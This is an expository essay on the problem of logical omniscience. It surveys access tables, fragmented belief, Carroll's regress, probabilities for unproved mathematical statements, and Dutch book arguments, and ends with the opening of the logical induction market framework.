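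Human memory has similar one-way entries. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't come up with the name. Does Jack believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden? If he does, he ought to manage both questions, and if he doesn't, he ought to manage neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of Jack's state must specify the task for which he can get at the information. They record this in what they call an access table. For the factoring program it would look like this:

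| Task | Equations available at once |
|---|---|
| Given two primes below 100, give their product | All 325 |
| Given one of the products, give its prime factors | None |

"Available" means the agent can use the information quickly, whether or not the agent had stored it beforehand. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh. Someone who orders a book wants it to arrive soon, and doesn't care whether the seller took it from a warehouse or printed it on demand. So a program that calculated 89 × 97 from scratch in a microsecond would have the same first row.

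The scheme allows a separate row for every question, but such a table would only list the agent's responses and explain no more than the plain lists of known sentences in the previous section. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture most of what the agent does and broad enough to show a pattern. They give no formula for this balance, and they don't claim that the rows match separate parts of a brain or a machine.

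### Watson and the note

The table becomes useful for decisions once each row contains probabilities. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, begin with a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson correctly answers a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has carelessly left a note with the answer within Watson's reach, and looking at it takes a tiny bit of effort.

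It is clearly reasonable for Watson to look, but standard decision theory implies that it isn't. The theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the usual laws of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, so Watson would already be certain of the answer and would gain nothing from the effort of looking.

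If Watson's probabilities could break those laws freely, he could think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny", which would be irrational for anyone who understands "and". He should at least respect the obvious entailments. But Elga and Rayo show that a single set of probabilities can't respect only those. If A obviously entails B, A's probability must be no higher than B's. Since any proof can be written as a chain of obvious steps, its starting point must again be no more probable than its conclusion.

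Incoherent probabilities, meaning ones that conflict with the laws of probability, can also make advice depend on wording. Suppose a pianist plays a key with the ring finger of the left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. An agent with incoherent probabilities may give these two descriptions of the same action different expected utilities.

Elga and Rayo instead give the agent several sets of probabilities, one for each row of the access table, and make each set coherent. They say an agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities in the row for its current situation. For an agent with only one row, this is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Watson's row for the seconds before noon doesn't include the answer, so he should look at the note.

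Elga and Rayo explain how a coherent row can leave a logical truth in doubt by treating the doubt as one about language. In some possible worlds people use "and" and "or" differently, and a row may not rule those worlds out. Elga and Rayo require that, whenever an agent attends to certain sentences, the row for that situation includes the facts about how "and", "or" and "not" apply to those sentences, but it may leave the rest open.

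A bet shows how this works. Let S be "it is sunny" and W be "it is windy". Moriarty's associate offers Watson a ticket that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Suppose Watson considers the sentence only as a whole and gives it a probability of 0.2. The ticket's expected gain is then 0.2 × £100 − £5, or £15, so if he applied the rule immediately, he would buy it. But he can think first, and he begins to consider the sentence's parts.

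1. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is.
2. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
3. So the whole sentence is true only if it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both.

Each step adds facts about the connectives to every row of Watson's table. By the end the sentence has probability 0, the expected gain is −£5, and he declines. Elga and Rayo apply the same rule to the choice of what to think about next, though how heavily to penalize further computation is a separate problem.

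They describe the logician Gottlob Frege in the same way. Frege understood his own system perfectly well, and each obvious inference in it was available to him in some situation. But he didn't notice that the system was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him and drew his attention to the one instance of his axiom that led to a contradiction.

The requirement may still be too demanding. Sinan Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo that a poker player might be considering whether the next card is an ace (4 chances in 52) or a heart (13 in 52), and know that one card in 52 is both. To meet the requirement, the player must then give "an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52 without any calculation, though plenty of sensible players would be slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limit of a simple model, and they doubt that any concise formula captures what is obvious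 to a human being. The requirement also doesn't specify what goes into each row, so anyone designing a program has to decide that, for instance by choosing how to index a table.

### Belief in separate compartments

Stalnaker's view that belief comes in separate states inspired access tables. His account of belief also gave him a reason to keep possible worlds despite the problem of omniscience. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that, on this account, to believe P is to be in a state that, under good conditions, one is in only if P is true. Whenever P is true, so is everything P entails, so a state that tracks P also tracks its consequences.

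Stalnaker gave two explanations for why people nevertheless seem ignorant of logical truths. One was that they don't know what a sentence expresses. On this account, a student who doubts a theorem is unsure whether that string of symbols expresses a truth. Stalnaker saw that this wasn't enough. If the student knows that the axioms express truths and that the rules lead only from truths to truths, closure under consequence implies that the student also knows, for each theorem, that it expresses a truth.

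So he added that one person may have several belief states at once, each consistent and deductively closed, which guide behaviour in different circumstances. Somebody might believe "it is raining" in one state and "if it is raining, the match is off" in another, and set out for the stadium without concluding that the match is off. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes an example from David Lewis's own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs about the street and the railway belonged to separate fragments of his beliefs, which never came into action together.

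Stalnaker also described a machine with this structure. It receives two whole numbers. Component A detects whether the first is odd, and component B does the same for the second. Together they carry enough information to determine whether the sum is odd, but while they are unconnected, nothing the machine does can depend on whether the sum is odd. Connecting them to a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of the numbers is odd lets the machine act on whether the sum is odd. But if the gate's output is the machine's only output, the machine can't act on whether the first number is odd, because it responds to two odd numbers exactly as it does to two even ones.

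### What separate compartments leave unexplained

In other cases, a reasoner fails to use what it already knows. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), describes making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. Someone could have warned him that the opponent could answer with a certain bishop move, that he would then have only two replies, and that each would allow checkmate. He already knew each of these facts, so he calls the failure one of access, not ignorance. He doesn't think impossible worlds help explain it, because he can't identify the impossible situation he supposedly took to be possible. It might be one where the bishop couldn't move, or one where its move posed no threat.

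Dividing an agent's beliefs into separate states seems more promising to Schwarz, but too crude. A player can typically put together two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fails with seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no model of divided belief that predicts this. He thinks a theory of such failures has to model how agents store and retrieve information. Retrieval can go wrong because the information is poorly indexed or too hard to convert into the form the choice requires. He isn't sure such a theory is possible, since the failures may reflect lower-level facts that have no simple, systematic description at the theory's level.

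Schwarz is right about the chess move, but "access" covers two different cases. The factoring program had stored the equation it needed, whereas the chess player had stored only the facts that imply the danger and had not yet drawn the conclusion. When checkmate is two moves away, it is natural to tell him that he knew about the danger all along. Hardly anyone would say this if checkmate were forty moves away, although the rules and the position would determine it just as fully.

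Soysal raised a related objection in 2022. A person trying to win a game of chess has the rules and the position in mind together, for that one task, so it is ad hoc to insist that the rules and the position must be in different belief states whenever the player misses something. Bjerring and Tang turn this into a general result. If one belief state contains some premises and the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them, the agent knows the conclusion in that state, however long the derivation, because the state is a set of possible worlds and so has the same defect as Hintikka's model. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to yield extremely complicated theorems.

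Bjerring and Tang consider several ways out.

- The agent never has the premises and the rules in the same state. Bjerring and Tang answer that nothing in cognitive science suggests such extreme division. It would also leave no guarantee that an agent draws even the simplest conclusions.
- The agent knows a rule in general but doesn't recognise a particular case of it. This does happen to people who misread a complicated formula. But the agent in the argument understands the sentences involved, so it is hard to see what would stop it recognising the case.
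- The conclusion isn't among the sentences to which the agent is attending, and so Elga and Rayo's requirement doesn't apply to it. But suppose the agent is attending to S, to W and to "S and W". Bjerring and Tang see no reason why "W and (S and W)", which has no other parts, should be out of view.

The last reply protects Elga and Rayo's formal model, which requires only facts about the particular sentences an agent is considering. But it also means that no row can contain a rule in its general form. First-year logic students learn rules in that form without becoming omniscient, and a model of limited reasoners should be able to represent that knowledge.

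*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* concludes that the right explanation is limits on processing, not divided belief. It describes a machine that takes two formulas and rewrites the first by a fixed rule until it matches the second or time runs out. If they match, the machine reports that the first entails the second. With time for one rewriting but not two, it detects that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but misses that s₁ entails s₃. The time limit fully explains this result without divided belief.

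The article also returns to Lewis's street. If one of his belief states contained "the street runs east–west" and "the street and the railway are parallel", then by closure it also contained "the railway does not run north–south", and there should have been some situation in which he acted on that belief. But he may never have been disposed to. If he had wanted to see more of the railway, he might always have set off north or south.

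Stalnaker accepted that division is only one reason a reasoner may be unable to use information it holds. Component A of his odd-and-even machine also holds all the information about whether the machine's first number is prime, but the machine would need more circuitry to use it. So the dispute is about whether belief is ever divided in the way he thought. For a program whose workings are known, the processing account, which resembles the earlier idea of knowledge as the output of an algorithm, is clearly the better guide. For people, the mechanism is mostly unknown, and the article doesn't claim to have solved the problem of omniscience for them.

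### A rule kept as a sentence

The machine that rewrites formulas applies its rule to them, whereas the students' textbook contains the rule as one more sentence. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, showed why this difference matters.

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, because it hasn't granted that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds that as premise D, which then requires another premise, and so on. Months later, he has written down a thousand and one steps by the Tortoise's count, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

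No reply to the dialogue appeared in Carroll's lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published the year before drew immediate responses. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

A program can be in the Tortoise's position. Suppose its store contains "8,633 = 89 × 97" and "if 8,633 = 89 × 97, then 8,633 is composite", but all it can do is report whether a given sentence is in the store. It will not find "8,633 is composite". Adding "if both of those sentences are true, then 8,633 is composite" would not help, and neither would any number of further sentences of this kind. A short piece of code that adds Y whenever the store contains X and "if X then Y" would supply the missing sentence.

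So a library of logical truths, however large, yields no conclusions until some procedure operates on it. This doesn't limit what programs can prove, because the procedure can be very simple. Modus ponens, with a routine for filling in a few axiom patterns, is enough to derive every law of propositional logic. Each rule doesn't need its own circuit either, because a programmer can store the rule's text as data and have another program, an interpreter, carry it out. The interpreter's instructions are also stored in memory as numbers, but this chain of stored instructions ends at the processor, whose gates apply their rules without looking anything up.

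Carroll's regress also helps to explain Bjerring and Tang's result. In a possible-worlds model, an agent that knows modus ponens has ruled out every world where it fails, so the agent already knows every conclusion the rule yields from what it knows. The model therefore treats storing a rule as enough to draw its conclusions, which the Tortoise showed it isn't. For the machine that rewrites formulas, knowing a rule means being disposed to apply it. The machine can have this disposition for all formulas and still have drawn only a few conclusions. Bjerring and Tang reply to a similar suggestion by saying that people can also know a rule as a piece of information, and that a possible-worlds model must account for this. That seems right as a criticism of the model, but it creates no puzzle about the machine.

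A program can have the right procedure and still not run it on the right sentences in time. Code that applies modus ponens to everything in the store may spend hours deriving conclusions that are irrelevant to the decision. The factoring program had a good search procedure, but it would have failed if limited to a hundred look-ups.

### What deduction teaches

It is puzzling that anyone learns anything by drawing a conclusion already implicit in the premises. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, starts from the dialogue in which Plato raised this question. Socrates asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square of side 2. The boy suggests 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. Socrates proposes the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that this gives the required 8.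 Since the answers were the boy's own, Socrates infers that he had the true notions in him from the start. Parikh finds this unsatisfying because it would make deduction unnecessary, yet Socrates had to lead the boy through a deduction to change his mind.

Parikh looks instead at what people choose to do. An agent's state of belief can change when it observes something, hears a sentence, or makes a deduction, which needs no outside input. For example, Jane is about to leave a building without an umbrella when she remembers that Jack came in earlier with a wet one. She had been too busy to think about it, but now she concludes that it must be raining. She has observed nothing new since Jack walked past, but she now has a reason to go back for her umbrella.

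Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. Schwarz observes that none of this was new information to her. But it gave her a quicker method, and she can now test 87 by adding 8 and 7. The factoring program could gain in the same way. If it stores the factors of 8,633 when it finds them, it can answer the next request with a single look-up.

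Parikh describes a simple arrangement for agents that have a language. The agent has a finite stock of sentences and a plan with steps such as "if φ, do this, otherwise do that". At such a step, it first checks the stock for φ or its denial. If neither is there, it can call a procedure that tries to derive one of them with its present resources, or to find out in some other way, as people look at their watches when somebody asks the time. Someone who plans to invite Jack and Jill to dinner if she sees them may have stored the sentence "Jill and Jack are in front of me". The exact sentence in her plan is not in the stock, but the procedure can easily derive it from the stored one. If the procedure returns no answer, she may take whatever action she thinks safest.

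Parikh counts her as believing φ, in the context of that plan, if she takes the action meant for φ. On this account, a person can assent to a sentence without acting on it, a gap that researchers have also measured in language models. The account also makes belief depend on whether anything prompts the agent to run the procedure. In one of Parikh's examples, a woman tells her husband that she has a doctor's appointment at half past two. Later she wonders whether he realised that she can't pick up their daughter at three. He could easily infer this, but he may never do so if nothing that afternoon makes him ask who is collecting the child.

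## What probability should an unproved statement have?

Parikh's test for belief has only two outcomes, since the agent either takes the action meant for φ or doesn't. Many decisions depend on how likely φ is. For example, a program that searches for a large prime number, without time to test every candidate, must estimate how likely a candidate is to be prime. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the usual estimate that, before any testing, a large number N has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. For a number of a thousand digits, the chance is about 1 in 2,300, even though nothing about the number is random.

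Gödel thought that one could also estimate probabilities for general statements. His example, quoted in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017), is the claim that for each n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π. According to Gödel, the probability of this claim converges towards 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, and at which n it would pass 0.999.

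MacFie interprets these probabilities through bets. If an agent thinks 60p is the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if a statement is true, the agent gives that statement a probability of 0.6. This interpretation doesn't determine which probability the agent should give. The standard answer, that an agent's probabilities should obey the laws of probability, doesn't work for mathematical statements.

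### Why the laws of probability require omniscience

Yuan states the laws that coherent probabilities for sentences must obey as three conditions:

- A law of logic has probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- The probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

Suppose A implies B. Then A is equivalent to "A and B", so these two have the same probability. By the third condition, the probability of B is the probability of "A and B" plus another term that can't be negative, so B is at least as probable as A.

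Garrabrant and colleagues use the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if no one has calculated the digit. The same holds for every other theorem.

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) asks whether mathematicians were really irrational to be less sure of Fermat's Last Theorem than of the Peano axioms before anyone had proved the theorem. Even the first proof Andrew Wiles presented publicly contained an error.

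The laws of probability may require less than this. A forum post, *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, argues that a poker player can use probabilities without assigning one to Fermat's Last Theorem, and needs certainty only about combinations such as "the next card is an ace or it isn't". But one reply points out that an agent whose language can't express the theorem has no probability for it, so the proposal doesn't help anyone who wants to bet on mathematics. The proposal also still requires certainty about every law built from "and", "or" and "not", which is a great deal to ask of an agent with limited time.

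### A sure loss that the loser can't see

The best-known argument for coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that incoherent agents are vulnerable to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose A and B are equivalent, but the agent hasn't noticed, and gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. A bookie who has noticed sells the agent a £1 ticket on A for 60p and buys a £1 ticket on B from the agent for 30p. Both prices are fair by the agent's own probabilities. Since the statements are equivalent, there are only two cases:

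| Agent's gain or loss | Both true | Both false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Ticket on B, sold for 30p | −70p | +30p |
| Total | −30p | −30p |

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that the bookie in this argument only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't. For example, an agent that gives a theorem a probability of 0.9 will accept 90p for a ticket that is certain to cost it £1. Only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every possible bookie.

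The argument does show that an agent can lose money through logical ignorance. An agent can also lose money by not knowing how a coin landed when the bookie has seen it, and nobody calls that ignorance irrational. Defenders of the argument answer that the agent loses on A and B however the world turns out. That is true, but the agent can't see this until it notices that A and B are equivalent.

A newer argument appeals to accuracy instead of money. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every logically possible world. Dogramaci replies that an accurate belief need not be rational. Someone who is certain of Fermat's theorem without ever having heard of a proof is perfectly accurate but has no good reason to be certain.

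### Rules for a reasoner who is still thinking

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Under such an approach, an agent's probabilities can change through thinking alone, whereas in ordinary probability theory they change only when the agent observes something.

In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, asked for an extension of the theory that counts the cost of thinking. Suppose an agent can win £10 by naming a distant digit of π, and the computer time needed to find the digit would cost £50. Coherence requires certainty about the digit, but an agent that paid to become certain would be £40 worse off. (When further computation is worth its cost is a question for a later section.)

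In the same year, Ian Hacking proposed that each law of probability should apply to an agent only once the agent knows the logical fact the law depends on. An agent that knows a statement is a logical truth must give it probability 1. An agent that knows two statements can't both be true must add their probabilities to get the probability of "one or the other". So the agent in the Dutch book may keep its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 until it learns that A and B are equivalent, and must then make the two probabilities equal.

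Hacking's rule fits ordinary judgements about who is being unreasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it gives no guidance before the agent knows the implication. The agent could just as well have started with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Mathematicians usually want advice at this stage, when they suspect a connection but can't yet prove it.

### Evidence that was already known

Logical learning also matters in empirical science. For decades astronomers had known that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the shift, and physicists took this as strong evidence for it. Yet the usual formula gives the old observation no weight. If E is the evidence and T the theory, Bayes' theorem gives

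P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E).

When the evidence E for a theory T is already certain, P(E) and P(E given T) are both 1, so conditioning on E doesn't change the probability of T. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that physicists had learned a logical fact, that T entails E. He gave the sentence "T entails E" a probability of its own, so that learning it could raise the probability of T. The ordinary conditional "if T then E" would not work, because anyone certain of E is already certain of that conditional and so can't learn it.

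The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's article. Suppose you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of its height and the radii of its two circular ends, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend tells you that if you set the height to 0, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. A correct formula must agree. If you had put a 10% chance on the formula being both wrong and in agreement, the chance of agreement was 50% + 10% = 60%, and your new confidence is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

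This seems a good account of why confidence rises when somebody discovers the connection, but a weaker one of why the evidence continues to count. Once physicists are certain both of Mercury's orbit and that relativity entails it, learning either again would not change their confidence in relativity, yet the orbit is still evidence for it. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's proposal, and he joined Hacking in calling for a weaker version of the Dutch book test.

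### The case for an omniscient ideal

Bayesians are philosophers who hold that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Most of them have kept the full requirement and call it an ideal. This is one of the three possible responses that Dogramaci distinguishes.

David Christensen defends logical omniscience as a rational ideal with an example about two hikers. Cherry is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is confident of this too, and that she is near a grizzly cub. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Kelly has made a serious reasoning error, but Cherry hasn't, because she lacks the second premise. So rationality requires people to respect the consequences of what they accept, but not to know every fact. Christensen argues that someone who eliminated every mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient.

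An ideal can be sound even if nobody can reach it. Garry Kasparov was a great chess player, and it is no insult to say that he did not play perfect chess. Declan Smithies adds that the logical facts themselves give everyone justification for believing every logical truth, and that an ideal thinker believes whatever it has justification to believe.

Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". An ideal theory might be one that ignores limits on time and memory. Ignoring them makes the theory easier to work with, but gives no reason to accept the absurd results that follow. Or an ideal person might be one who never breaks a rule of rationality. A defender of the theory then needs a rule that requires people to produce every proof they can. Dogramaci sees no such rule, since following "Calculate faster!" would make someone an ideal calculator rather than an ideally rational person.

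Dogramaci explains the hikers with an idea from Gilbert Harman, who held that people shouldn't clutter their minds with pointless consequences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". People have to draw a simple conclusion only if they are interested in it or ought to be, and Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. The same condition keeps a series of easy steps from adding up to a requirement of omniscience, because a long proof passes through many intermediate statements that don't interest the agent. It also undermines the comparison with chess, since a player has to make some move but a believer may leave a question alone. Dogramaci replies to Smithies that having justification for a belief makes it permissible to hold, not obligatory.

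Despite these objections, Christensen's ideal can still be used to grade an answer afterwards, as a chess program can be used to grade Kasparov's moves. But an agent that has to bet before finding a proof can't follow the instruction to be certain of whichever side is true.

### Possibilities that the agent has not ruled out

Dogramaci next considers Robbie Williams's strategy, which keeps the laws of probability but replaces the logically possible worlds with the worlds that the agent thinks possible. Williams had in mind philosophers who, because of paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", doubt that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. Asking them to be certain of all such statements seems too demanding.

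Dogramaci objects that nobody could ever break the resulting rules. A logic student might follow a correct proof, be certain of all its premises, and still doubt the conclusion. To comply with the rules, the student only has to say that the conclusion might be false for them. Similarly, someone might give rain a probability of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. That looks like a mistake if they think rain and snow exclude each other, but we can always describe them as thinking that it might do both.

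In comments on a draft, Williams suggested that an agent's commitment to a particular logic could limit what counts as possible for it. He accepted that this brings back the original difficulty, because anyone committed to classical logic and confident of the Peano axioms would again have to be confident of Fermat's theorem.

Dogramaci's own strategy builds on Hacking's and ties the rules to what an agent is considering, or ought to be considering, and is in a position to know. He assumes that this includes simple consequences of what the agent knows, but not remote theorems for which it has no proof. He also wants rules for reasoning, which specify how to revise probabilities and on what basis. For example, a detective who can know that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder must adjust the two probabilities until they add up to 1, and must do so because of that knowledge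 rather than reaching the same numbers through muddled reasoning and luck.

These rules seem right but incomplete. They depend heavily on the phrase "in a position to know", which Dogramaci doesn't define, and he finds it hard to state when an agent may *not* be certain. Like Hacking's proposal, they also don't determine a probability for an open conjecture.

Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea in more mathematical detail. He applies the Dutch book argument to the worlds that an agent hasn't yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, including any that are logically impossible. An agent is then irrational only if its bets lose money in all of these worlds.

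Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to A, B and C, where C is the statement "A or B", but the agent hasn't noticed this. As far as it knows, the three statements could be true or false in any of eight combinations, so it can give them any probabilities, even ones that make C less likely than A. Once it notices what C says, only four combinations remain. The probability of C must then be at least as high as that of A and that of B, and no higher than their sum. If the agent later learns that A and B can't both be true, the probability of C must equal that sum.

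Pettigrew also derives a rule for changing the numbers. The agent's probabilities must correspond to some way of spreading weight over the open combinations, and logical learning removes combinations and scales up the rest. In his example the agent already knows that C is "A or B", and then learns that A and B are not both true:

| Combination | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
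| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The probability of A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, B from 2/3 to 3/5, and C from 3/4 to 7/10. An agent that plans to update in any other way is open to a Dutch book, with bets placed before and after it learns the new information.

Pettigrew answers Dogramaci's charge of emptiness by separating ruling out a possibility from setting a probability. An agent can work through a proof, rule out every case where the conclusion fails, and through some malfunction remain only 50% sure of it, which breaks the rule. He also recovers part of the omniscient ideal. If reasoning used no resources, an agent could never expect to end up worse off by doing more of it, so an agent without limits on time or memory ought to be logically omniscient. Observation would still use resources, so the agent need not know every fact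 about the world. This seems the best version of the ideal, because it explains why omniscience would be required of such an agent and not of anyone else.

### Probabilities for every sentence at once

With all eight combinations open, Pettigrew's agent may still choose any numbers, but some choices are better than others. MacFie points out that methods have to be compared on a whole class of questions, because the best answer to a single question is always 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a quarter of the statements in some class are true and an agent can't tell which. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, answering 0.25 every time gives an average penalty of 0.1875, while answering 0.5 gives 0.25. MacFie adds that judging methods by their worst case would be useless, since 0.5 would then be the best answer to every problem the agent can't solve exactly.

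Other researchers have tried to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language together. Haim Gaifman defined coherence for this purpose in 1964. A model of PA is any structure in which all the axioms of PA are true. Models agree about every theorem but may differ on statements that PA leaves open, such as whether PA is consistent. Yuan describes a result, probably Gaifman's, that probabilities giving every theorem of PA probability 1 are coherent exactly when they can be read as the chance that a sentence is true in a randomly chosen model. A reasoner with such probabilities can be unsure whether PA is consistent but must be certain of every digit of π.

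A limited reasoner's probabilities can therefore become coherent only in the limit of unlimited thought. In 2012 Abram Demski described coherent probabilities that a program can approach in this way, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* outlines the idea. A process draws sentences at random for ever, with some chance of drawing each one, and keeps a sentence only if it is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process keeps it at some point. No program can recognise every inconsistency, but a program can search for longer at each stage, and its estimates converge as it finds more inconsistencies.

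Such probabilities can respond badly to new proofs. Suppose A and B each have probability 1/2 and seem unrelated, so that each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Someone then proves that A implies B, which rules out "A and not B" and leaves the other three combinations equally likely. A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which true implications to reveal can use this effect to push a statement's probability down by showing what it implies, or up by showing what implies it. The article compares this to how people may lose confidence in the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, when they learn of its paradoxical consequences. Sam Eisenstat later found starting probabilities, and a way of updating them, that nobody can manipulate like this and that still converge to coherence.

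### Requirements that no program can meet together

Gödel expected the probability of his claim about π to approach 1 as the evidence accumulated. Gaifman turned this expectation into a general requirement, and it is one of four that look reasonable for a mathematical reasoner:

- **Computable approximability**: a program gives each statement a probability at every stage, and these probabilities settle down to a limit.
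- **Weak coherence**: in the limit, a reasoner that is certain of A is certain of whatever provably follows from A, and gives the denial of what follows probability 0.
- **Gaifman inductivity**: if a statement has the form "every number has this property", a program can check each case, and every case holds, then the statement's probability approaches 1.
- **Non-dogmatism**: the reasoner avoids extreme probabilities for statements that it can't prove or disprove.

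The last two conditions conflict if read literally. Gödel's sentence G amounts to "no number is the code of a proof of G", which is a true generalisation whose cases can each be checked but which has no proof in PA. Gaifman inductivity requires its probability to approach 1, and strict non-dogmatism forbids this. But non-dogmatism can be weakened to require only that no true statement has a limiting probability of 0.

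Even then, no program can meet all four requirements, as Will Sawin and Demski proved at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. As MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises the result, a reasoner that becomes certain of true generalisations of this kind, and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the next level of complexity. These statements have the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where a program can check each pair of x and y. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

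A sentence about the program's own probabilities shows where the conflict comes from. With Gödel's method, we can write a sentence D that is true exactly when, for every positive whole number k, the program gives D a probability below 1/k at some stage after stage k.

1. Suppose D is false. Then for some k, the program gives D a probability of at least 1/k at every stage after k.
2. That is a true generalisation, and anyone can check each case by running the program. By Gaifman inductivity, its probability approaches 1.
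3. The generalisation implies that D is false. By weak coherence, the probability of D approaches 0. But it never drops below 1/k after stage k, which is a contradiction.
4. So D is true. Its probability therefore falls below 1/k at some stage after k, however large k is. Since the probabilities settle down to a limit, that limit must be 0.

The program ends up certain that a true statement is false, which violates even the weaker form of non-dogmatism. More computing time doesn't help, because the argument already lets computing time grow without bound.

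Anyone designing such a reasoner therefore has to give something up. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities that satisfy both Gaifman inductivity and non-dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues call these probabilities quite desirable, but no program can approximate them. A program can approximate Demski's probabilities, but they don't satisfy Gaifman inductivity. If PA can't prove a true generalisation, the generalisation's denial is consistent with the axioms and has some chance of being drawn first, so the generalisation never reaches probability 1.

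Garrabrant and colleagues make the same choice as Demski in their proposal, which treats probabilities as market prices. If Gödel's claim about π is true but unprovable in the system such a reasoner uses, checking more digits will never bring the claim's probability all the way to 1.

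## Can a computer learn logical patterns ahead of proof?

The Dutch book argument asks too much of limited reasoners because the bookie may know any logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but restrict the bookies to computer programs that must work out each day's bets reasonably quickly. They call a reasoner a logical inductor if no such program can keep winning money from it without limit while risking only a limited loss, and they proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor.

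A logical inductor learns to give many theorems high probabilities long before their proofs appear. By contrast, a program that lists the theorems of PA can give each statement a probability of 0 until its proof turns up, and 1 afterwards. This program is eventually right about every theorem, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act before the proof arrives.

### The market

A logical inductor works in stages called days, while a separate process gradually supplies it with theorems. In the standard example, the list for day n, written D_n, contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The theorems could instead come from a shared database to which mathematicians send machine-checked proofs. The list is finite on every day, and theorems are never removed from it.

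Each day the reasoner also sets a price between £0 and £1 for a share in every sentence. A share in φ, like MacFie's ticket, is worth £1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. P_n(φ) is the price of a share in φ on day n, in pounds, and serves as the probability of φ.

The prices record only the reasoner's explicit beliefs. A reasoner that hasn't yet counted the ones in "1 + 1 + ... + 1 is even" can price that sentence at 50p and change the price later.

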